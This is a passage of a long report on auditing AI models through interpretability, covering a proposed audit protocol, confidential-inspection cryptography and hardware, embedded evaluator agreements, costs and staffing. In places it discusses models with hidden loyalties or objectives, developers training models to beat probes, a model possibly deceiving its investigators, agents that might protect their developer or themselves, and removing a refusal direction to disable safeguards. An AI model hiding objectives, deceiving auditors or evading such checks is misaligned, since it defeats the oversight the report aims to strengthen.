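1. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", which the auditor can check on test cases that the auditor controls. Their example is refusing to give detailed help with making bioweapons.
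2. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three lines of evidence: a linear probe that predicts when a prompt calls for a refusal, a patching experiment that finds components the model needs in order to refuse, and a comparison showing that the probe's signal or the circuit appeared during safety training.
3. Before the evaluation, the auditor or another independent body sets minimum results. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The parties can agree on stricter limits but not looser ones.
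4. The auditor repeats the analysis inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that keeps the weights and training data secret.
5. The parties fix a computing budget in advance, such as one day on an Nvidia H100 chip. This stops the developer from running up costs and the auditor from searching until something turns up.
6. The auditor publishes a report whether the results were reproduced fully, partly or not at all.

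The publication rule is the strongest element. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 20 developers try it and publish only their successes, there is about a 64% chance that the public will see at least one pass.

The minimum results need more work. *AgentDecept*'s probe would easily meet the AUROC minimum, yet it caught fewer than one in five cases at a strict threshold. A better rule would require a minimum catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The minimum for removing components may also be too easy to meet. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, a fall to 95% would be enough, but such a small fall is weak evidence that those components are central to refusal. Any positive before-and-after difference counts, even one small enough to be noise.

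Repeating the developer's analysis catches invented results but may miss mistaken ones. The auditor follows the developer's published code, so an error like the one in the code for Apollo's probe would produce the same wrong answer.

### Trying the protocol on Acme

The claim that a model has no hidden favouritism is too vague for this protocol. The developer could instead claim that the model's purchasing advice to customers reliably stays the same when someone swaps Acme's name with a comparable rival's. The auditor can check that with a private set of questions.

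The three lines of evidence fit this claim badly. Models that refuse to help with bioweapons usually learned to refuse during safety training, so researchers can look for what changed. But a model may treat Acme fairly simply because it never learned to do otherwise. There may then be no fairness circuit to remove and no relevant change during safety training, so an honest developer could fail the audit.

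A dishonest developer could pass the protocol. Its model might have a real safeguard against favouritism that meets every limit, but also an undetected loyalty to Acme that, like the loyalty to Bird Labs, is active only for some customers. The protocol is better at showing that a safeguard exists than at ruling out a hidden objective, even though claims about hidden objectives were a main reason for proposing it.

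Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small patching experiments are already feasible in sealed hardware for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They call full patching experiments on models with more than 405 billion weights aspirational. They hope that by 2028 a developer will be able to include the results of a 72-hour sealed audit in its submission under the EU AI Act.

### Does the protocol make weak evidence look strong?

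Seth and Sankarapu argue that current audits draw conclusions their evidence doesn't support, and critics could say the same of their protocol. A probe result can be reproducible but have little to do with safety. A certificate listing an AUROC, an effect size and a cryptographic record of the audit might look much more conclusive to a regulator than a set of transcripts, even if it showed less. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal.

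They reply that no single line of evidence would be decisive. A probe may detect something irrelevant and a patching experiment may mislead, but all three methods are less likely to be wrong in the same direction. They would reconsider their whole position if, within two or three years, such pilots did no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

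The reply depends on the three methods failing independently. If each wrongly passes a bad model 20% of the time, all three will pass it only 0.8% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always fail together. In this protocol, the methods share the developer's code and much of the same data, and the before-and-after comparison may examine the same signal that the probe reads. A developer could also train a model to produce convincing results on all three.

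Auditors could measure how much the errors overlap by running the whole protocol on altered and unaltered models before using it on a real one. Until they do, a regulator could reasonably treat a model's failing the audit as grounds for an inquiry, but should give a pass little weight when deciding whether to allow its release.

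## Can a model be inspected without giving away its secrets?

An auditor can study a model without taking a copy of its weights, for example by working on the developer's computers. But the auditor still learns other secrets and has to trust those machines. Cryptography can hide much more, and a provider can now use it to prove which model wrote a reply. That proof doesn't cover what the model's activations mean. In practice, most inspections of closed models depend on contracts.

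### What developers and states fear losing

The weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them has the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Rivals would also like to know a model's architecture and how the developer trained it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Records of real conversations contain users' private data. A state has similar worries about the models its armed forces use, and an inspection might also reveal what the models are used for.

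Inspections also create new secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who retrain a model or test its safety filters learn how to get around its safeguards. Interpretability findings can be especially useful to an attacker. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern in the activations, and that removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests. The refusal components requested under Seth and Sankarapu's protocol would help an auditor check the safeguard, but someone who had stolen the weights could use the same information to disable it.

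An evaluator who holds such information becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to query public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses. Under a policy METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules can't prevent every leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

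### Why interpretability exposes more than querying

Even a little grey-box access can reveal how a developer built its model. Suppose a toy model scores three possible next words by multiplying one hidden number by 1, 2 and −1. The scores might be 3, 6 and −3 for one prompt and 5, 10 and −5 for another. Every list of scores is a multiple of every other, so an outsider can tell that a single hidden number produced them all. With a real model, an outsider can collect many lists of scores and work out how many hidden numbers produced them, which is the model's width. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models in 2024, in work cited by Charnock and colleagues.

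Interpretability tools often need far more than word scores. A layer that produces 8,192 activations per token generates about 16 kilobytes of data for each one. If an auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens, the activations from that layer fill about 16 terabytes, more than 100 times the size of a 70-billion-weight model. A rival could learn a lot from that data. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps including its weights.

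One proposal defines three levels of access, each combining a type of model access with an amount of background information. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update. The proposal suggests white-box access when a model has made a large jump in capability, when a release decision depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools make it safe enough.

### Working on site or through an interface

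| Method | What the auditor doesn't get | Extra computing | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on site | Copies of files | None | The auditor's staff and the developer's machines |
| Remote interface | Weights and raw activations | Little | The developer, to run the right model and return true results |
| Trusted execution environment | Anything except the agreed results | Usually under 7% for text generation | The chip maker and the physical security of the machine |
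| Zero-knowledge proof | Anything except the proved statement | About 72 to 94 times | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Secure multi-party computation | Anything except the agreed result | 44 seconds for one run of a 13-billion-weight model | The cryptography, and each side to supply true inputs |

An auditor working on site uses the developer's equipment. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every action, escorts, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. These make it hard to copy files, but auditors still remember what they see, so developers rely on non-disclosure agreements to keep them from sharing it.

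With a remote interface, the auditor sends code to the developer's server and gets back only a limited result, such as a probe's score. But the scores can reveal the model's activations. Suppose a model has two activations, 3 and 4. A probe that multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0 returns 3, and a probe that does the reverse returns 4, so the auditor learns both. Recovering a list of 8,192 activations would take 8,192 suitably chosen probes on the same token.

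The developer could answer each of the auditor's questions with only "yes" or "no". A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits, which is far too little to copy the weights but enough to reveal the number of layers and the amount of training data. The developer would therefore want to read the auditor's code before running it. Reading it would also show the developer how to defeat the test. The auditor can't see whether the server ran the code on the right model.

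### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment could protect both sides from each other. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The parties agree on the audit code and on which results may leave the chip.
2. The chip loads the code, calculates its fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is an attestation.
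3. Each party checks the attestation. If it matches the agreed code, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions.
4. The chip runs the audit on the decrypted data and releases only the agreed results.

Sealed operation slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% in a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues. It hardly slowed the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion weights. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data on and off the chip, so an audit that stored large numbers of activations elsewhere could be slowed more.

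Physical access is a bigger problem. In 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server systems, which could then be used to forge attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs access to the machine's memory hardware, which is easy for a developer to get if the audit runs in its own data centre. The parties could put the machine somewhere neutral, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

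Sealed hardware also suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation. Work like the blue team's in the sandbagging game would be much slower if the developer had to approve new code for each idea. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves can require all parties to be online at once. They think these tools will probably need to be more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

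### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another of a fact without revealing the information behind it. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

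Language-model proofs don't need this back-and-forth. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that does this. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

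*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's main performance figures. A single H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Creating the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model. Per chip, proving the replies took about 72 times as much computing as generating them, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

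That takes a lot of computation, but progress has been very fast. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. Even a model with only 8 billion weights took 150 seconds per token on one processor core, according to a 2025 preprint cited in *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post by noze.

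FlashProve proves which model produced a reply, but an interpretability audit would also need proof of what happened inside the model. Including a linear probe in the proof should add little computation, because the probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself. Proving the training of a sparse autoencoder would be much harder. At 110 tokens per second, proving the model's own calculations on a billion tokens would take one H100 about 105 days, not counting any proof about the autoencoder.

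The software could also contain mistakes. The team used the proof assistant Lean to check FlashProve's main security guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that people run, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Secure multi-party computation

A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's weights from the auditor, but the developer has to know which probe to run. Secure multi-party computation could hide the probe as well, because the parties split each secret number into random-looking shares and calculate with those.

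For example, the developer might hide the weight 7 by keeping the number 52 and giving the auditor −45. The auditor can't work out the weight from −45 alone. If the parties want to double the hidden weight, each doubles its own share, and the results, 104 and −90, add up to 14. Adding hidden numbers is just as easy. But multiplying two hidden numbers requires the parties to exchange extra information, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

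In 2024, Kanav Gupta and colleagues reported that their system SIGMA took 44 seconds to run a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. A newer protocol can run the 70-billion-weight version much faster. It protects the user's questions but lets the servers see the weights, so it wouldn't help a developer keep them secret.

Running the model normally and using the secret calculation only for the probe would take less computation. The auditor could then keep the probe secret, which would make it harder for the developer to train a model to defeat it. But the developer could feed in activations from another model, so the auditor would also need proof that they came from the model being audited.

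### Is the inspected model the one in use?

A developer could show the auditor a harmless model and give customers a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a similar problem for customers. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the replies, and customers couldn't rule out either just because the answers were good.

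A fingerprint of the weights can help show that the public service runs the model that was inspected. The developer commits to the weights before the audit, and the auditor checks that the inspected model matches the commitment. After release, the developer proves that the same weights produced the service's replies, using either zero-knowledge proofs or attestations from the chips that run the model.

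The developer needs to prove only a sample of its replies. Suppose it secretly uses another model for 1% of replies, and an inspector demands proofs for 300 replies chosen at random after customers have received them. The inspector has about a 95% chance of picking at least one reply from the wrong model. Proving one reply in every 1,000 would add less than 10% to the developer's computing, even at FlashProve's highest measured overhead.

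Other methods, mainly for open models, need less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) records compact fingerprints of a model's activations as it writes. Someone else with the same model can recalculate them with a fraction of the original computation. For a closed model, the checker would need access to the weights, perhaps in sealed hardware. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Buenos Aires has helped to develop CommitLLM, in which a provider runs an open model on its usual chips, commits to what it ran, and answers audits later. The center's researchers think that statistical fingerprints are too easy to fool and that zero-knowledge proofs need too much computation for everyday use.

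A model with matching weights can still behave differently if its system prompt or safety filters change, so the developer would have to commit to those too. Otherwise, a change like the one to Grok's prompt would leave the fingerprint the same. Ordinary updates, such as retraining the model slightly or compressing it to save money, do change the fingerprint, but the inspector can't tell from it whether the difference matters.

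Fingerprints also can't show that a developer has no other models. A company might use its most capable model only internally, so no customer would receive replies that an inspector could check. Finding such a model would require information from staff or records, or some way of monitoring the company's chips.

### What the contracts allow

Developers have so far relied mainly on contracts to protect their secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and even the terms of the agreement were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

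Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued in September 2026 that testing a finished model was no longer enough, because some recent incidents had arisen much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Anthropic had already promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar pledge. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

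| Evaluator and developer | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control measures; six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
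| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of internal alignment tests; six weeks | No published results about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

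METR's staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Outside assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under the rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some safety documents, and can use some of their own tools. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.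 Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. It can take disputes to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

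Only Goodfire's assignment centres on interpretability, and it is the least like an audit. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. This may be a very good way for OpenAI to use interpretability, but a rival would want an evaluator whose main job was to test OpenAI's claims.

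### When the evidence stays secret

METR's first major report under the new arrangement showed that a developer can withhold a lot of evidence without controlling the conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

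An evaluator who sees both the public and private versions of a report can still tell readers something useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements from August. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but readers could learn only from METR how close the estimate was to 2.

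In March, METR (2026) also assessed redactions in its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

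The right to disclose redactions discourages a developer from hiding evidence just because it is embarrassing. Apollo Research has a similar right, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can also say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said in conversation. But readers still can't check the missing evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks secrecy is a serious obstacle while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can apply agreed rules to private records, but an AI evaluator has to make many debatable judgements. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't challenge those judgements or use them to develop better standards. This applies strongly to interpretability, because two competent auditors can find different circuits in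 the same model.

### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

An evaluator who works inside a company for months may come to see things as its staff do, or avoid criticism that could end the arrangement. People call this capture. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside.

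Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Such rules can remove an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't cover friendships or an evaluator's wish to keep its access. METR publicised Anthropic's redactions and questioned its wording, which is some evidence against capture, but one report early in the relationship can't show how METR will behave after several years.

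The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority. A bank can't refuse its examiners, because their power comes from the law, but AI companies can still decline outside tests. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. A developer may give deep access to an evaluator it chose and none to one it dislikes.

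### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission access that a developer can't revoke, and Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The same protection covers information that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk provide under Article 55.

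A developer therefore can't refuse an inspection just because its weights are a trade secret. It could still argue that the Commission doesn't strictly need a copy of the weights when it could get its answer through a remote interface or sealed hardware. That argument will become stronger as these tools improve. The Commission may prefer the tools anyway, since holding a copy of a frontier model's weights would make it a target for thieves.

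Secrecy also limits who can use the results. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have suitable confidentiality agreements, and rival developers have no right to see it. If the Commission inspected a model's internals and found no sign of a hidden objective, a rival would probably learn the conclusion but not the evidence, so it would have to decide how far to trust the Commission.

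## What would such audits cost, and who could carry them out?

An auditor with access to a frontier model could run linear probes on it with almost no extra computing, but training sparse autoencoders for every layer would be a large engineering project. In most audits, though, staff would cost more than computers, and too few people can do the work.

### Cheap and expensive methods

A hypothetical frontier model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 activations per token. It uses 100 billion weights for each token, which takes about 100 billion multiplications.

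A linear probe on one layer adds 16,384 multiplications, less than a millionth of the model's computation. On Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, two Goodfire employees discuss lightweight probes that add almost no delay. Most of the expense is in collecting labelled examples, such as the 153,000 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

A sparse autoencoder compares the same 16,384 activations with each of its features. With a million features, that takes about 16 billion multiplications, or 16% of the model's own work. Running autoencoders on all 100 layers would take about 16 times as much work as running the model, and training them would take even more.

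Circuit tracing needs networks called transcoders, which imitate the model's layers using readable features. People then have to interpret the graphs it produces. Anthropic said in March 2025 that this took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes understanding a frontier model across all its pretraining text as prohibitively expensive, and suggests studying a narrow range of tasks instead. That would help an auditor check whether a model favours a particular company, but not rule out every hidden objective.

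### Storing the activations

At two bytes per number, the imaginary model produces 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes of activations per token, or about 3.3 megabytes. A billion tokens would produce about 3.3 petabytes, enough to fill 165 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Recording activations at three places in each layer, as some projects do, would triple that.

Auditors can avoid most of this by running their tools at the same time as the model, keeping the results and discarding the activations.

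| What the auditor keeps | Average size per token | Size for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 3.3 megabytes | 3.3 petabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 33 kilobytes | 33 terabytes |
| Activations from one layer, for one token in 100 | 330 bytes | 330 gigabytes |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 gigabytes |

An auditor who keeps only the scores can't answer a new question without running the model again. The developer would therefore have to keep that exact version available, perhaps for years.

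Whether it is cheaper to store activations or generate them again depends on who owns the equipment. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost Google DeepMind less than a tenth as much as generating them again. For an auditor who rents storage and chips, generating them again could be cheaper. At $20 per terabyte a month, a typical cloud price, storing 3.3 petabytes costs about $66,000 a month. Generating the activations again would take about 140 hours of H100 time at 40% of the chips' top speed, or about $420 at $3 an hour. Real runs are less efficient and so would cost more, but the difference is large.

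### What the largest projects used

Gemma Scope is a set of more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. To build it, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At the speed they report, training one autoencoder with 131,000 features took about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. The whole project would have taken very roughly 44,000 hours on an H100, which would cost $130,000 at the same $3 an hour. A well-funded auditor could afford that, but the largest Gemma 2 model has only 27 billion weights, and the project covered three of its 46 layers.

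Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes a successor to Gemma Scope that covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model. The successor required about five times as much storage as the original, although the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, the same as the largest Gemma 2 model.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. They trained one on a single layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing. An auditor who relied on that autoencoder could miss a lot of what the layer contained. Anthropic trained an even larger one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and its researchers thought that finding every feature in every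 layer would take much more computing than training the model had.

Goodfire has worked on the largest open models. Its *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes using its own software to run DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* explains that most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so the company also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. For Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, Goodfire modified existing software for running models so that it could record activations, according to *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

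| Year | Model | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million features, about 12 million of them active |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens |
| 2024 | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion weights | More than 30 million features; about 22 petabytes stored |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | Two autoencoders |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion weights | About 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion weights in the tools |
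| 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion weights | 3 billion activations collected overnight |

Handling this much data takes engineers as well as storage. Activations have to be shuffled before an autoencoder trains on them, or it may learn patterns that come only from their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes how the company shuffled 100 terabytes of activations from a small research model in 2023. Its first method took days because every computer had to read all the data. The team then wrote a version that shuffles in several passes and can handle petabytes. In 2024 the team had 18 members, wanted at least five more senior engineers, and expected engineering to be one of the main limits on progress. An outside auditor would have to solve similar problems or borrow the developer's solutions.

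### What the staff would cost

The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, gives some idea of labour costs. AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, an assignment like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, with six people for four months, would cost about $930,000.

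Behavioural testing is often cheaper than auditing a model's internals. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, or less than $2 a run. Running one frontier model through a harder benchmark once can cost $2,829. An audit of model internals therefore has to give a regulator information that thousands of extra behavioural tests wouldn't.

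Nonprofits can now offer salaries close to those at AI companies. METR advertised pay of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026) reports a later METR advertisement offering $402,048 to $578,583 for an investigator of cyber incidents. In 2025 Anthropic advertised roughly $315,000 to $560,000 for interpretability engineers, plus shares, which a nonprofit can't match. The UK AI Security Institute offered its most senior researchers about £145,000 that year, or about $190,000. Public bodies are therefore at the greatest disadvantage in hiring, though they would have the most authority to use an audit's findings.

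Small evaluators also have to protect developers' secrets. METR increased its spending on security after the attacks in March and May. Ottenheimer estimates that the credits stolen in the first attack were worth about $600,000, which is more than most of the jobs above pay in a year.

### Too few auditors

Higher salaries alone may not solve the shortage. According to 金融界, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says the organization can raise the money it needs but can't find enough qualified people. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, and Barnes would like many times more. There is no reliable count of the people who could audit a frontier model's internals, but they must be a small part of an already small field.

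Demand for outside audits is growing quickly. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring outside audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. METR had a team of six at Anthropic. If eight developers each needed a team that size, they would need 48 auditors in total, which is more than METR's entire staff.

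Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Without one, he told Krywko, nobody can audit that part of the work. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none.

An audit of a whole company probably needs people with different kinds of expertise. An expert in reading activations, for example, may not notice a flaw in the tasks that a developer uses for reinforcement learning. Checking a narrower claim takes fewer people. To check whether a model favours a particular company, a team might need one person to search the training data, another to run probes and patching experiments, and an engineer who knows how the developer runs the model for customers.

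In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. These would protect auditors' independence, but would probably worsen the shortage of qualified auditors at first, because AI companies already employ many of the people with the right skills.

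A few organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, already do much of this work, and all five are based in the United States or Britain. A regulator in another country would have to rely on them or spend years training its own staff. If these organisations all used the same probe, they could all miss the same hidden objective.

### Depending on the developer

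METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models. Its investigation of an OpenAI security incident in 2026 depended even more on the company. Ottenheimer, a harsh critic of METR, notes that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled. On their first two visits they had 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and they received the full set only on the third. They also used about $400,000 in donated credits for an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and acknowledged that their analysis could be wrong if that model had deceived them.

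METR was open about these limits, and the investigation may still have been much better than none. But the arrangement would worry a rival that suspected OpenAI of hiding something, because OpenAI chose much of the evidence and made the tool that helped to read it.

Interpretability tools can create a similar dependence, even if a developer shares them freely. Alibaba's Qwen team published a set of autoencoders called Qwen Scope, which leaves out unusually large activations, but the team didn't specify the cutoff. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to guess, and tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size. An auditor using such a tool might not know which activations it wasn't trained to interpret.

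### AI agents, shared tools and public computers

AI agents could do much of the engineering. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit software for zero-knowledge proofs. Over six months, its agents built several analysis tools and a mathematical model of the software. The tools found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money, and the agents' work also produced 95 proofs that a computer could check.

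AI models are a harder case because no proof checker can confirm that an agent has interpreted a feature correctly. In AuditBench, agents sometimes failed to follow up on strong evidence. Agents would save the most time on work that people can easily check, such as writing code to collect activations or finding prompts that make a model misbehave.

An auditor who used the developer's model as an agent would also have to consider whether that model might protect the developer or itself. Using a rival's model would avoid this problem but give the rival influence over the result. An open model that the auditor runs would be more independent, though probably less capable. Auditors could run two agents from different companies and examine the cases where the agents disagree.

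Developers could also supply reusable tools, such as sparse autoencoders. These are expensive to train and few open ones exist, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, released a set for Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights. Once an autoencoder exists, an auditor can often find relevant features with a few prompts.

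The auditor would still need to test a tool supplied by the company under audit. It could do this by training its own autoencoders for a few randomly chosen layers. Their features would differ from those of the developer's autoencoders even if the developer were honest, so the auditor should compare how well both sets detect known examples, such as recommendations of Acme in a model trained to favour it. The developer shouldn't know in advance which layers or examples the auditor will choose.

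Public computing would make auditors less dependent on developers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research facility that received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation in 2024, runs large open models that researchers can share. Researchers write experiments on ordinary computers and send them to the facility, which runs them and returns the results. The facility has offered access to a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. A company may withdraw a similar service at any time. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes an interface that let outsiders use the company's autoencoders, but Goodfire discontinued the interface in February 2026.

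A public facility can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. Audits of closed models would therefore mostly take place on the developer's computers or in sealed hardware. Sealed hardware usually slows text generation only slightly. Public funding would also put pressure on auditors, since a government might not want them to embarrass a company it relies on.

Public facilities could be most useful for training auditors. People could practise on open models with planted objectives, and the facility could record how often they found the objectives and how often they reported one in a model that had none. A regulator could then choose auditors partly on their results. The training would also let people outside the AI companies learn the work before a developer trusts them with a closed model.

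## Could rival states use interpretability to check each other?

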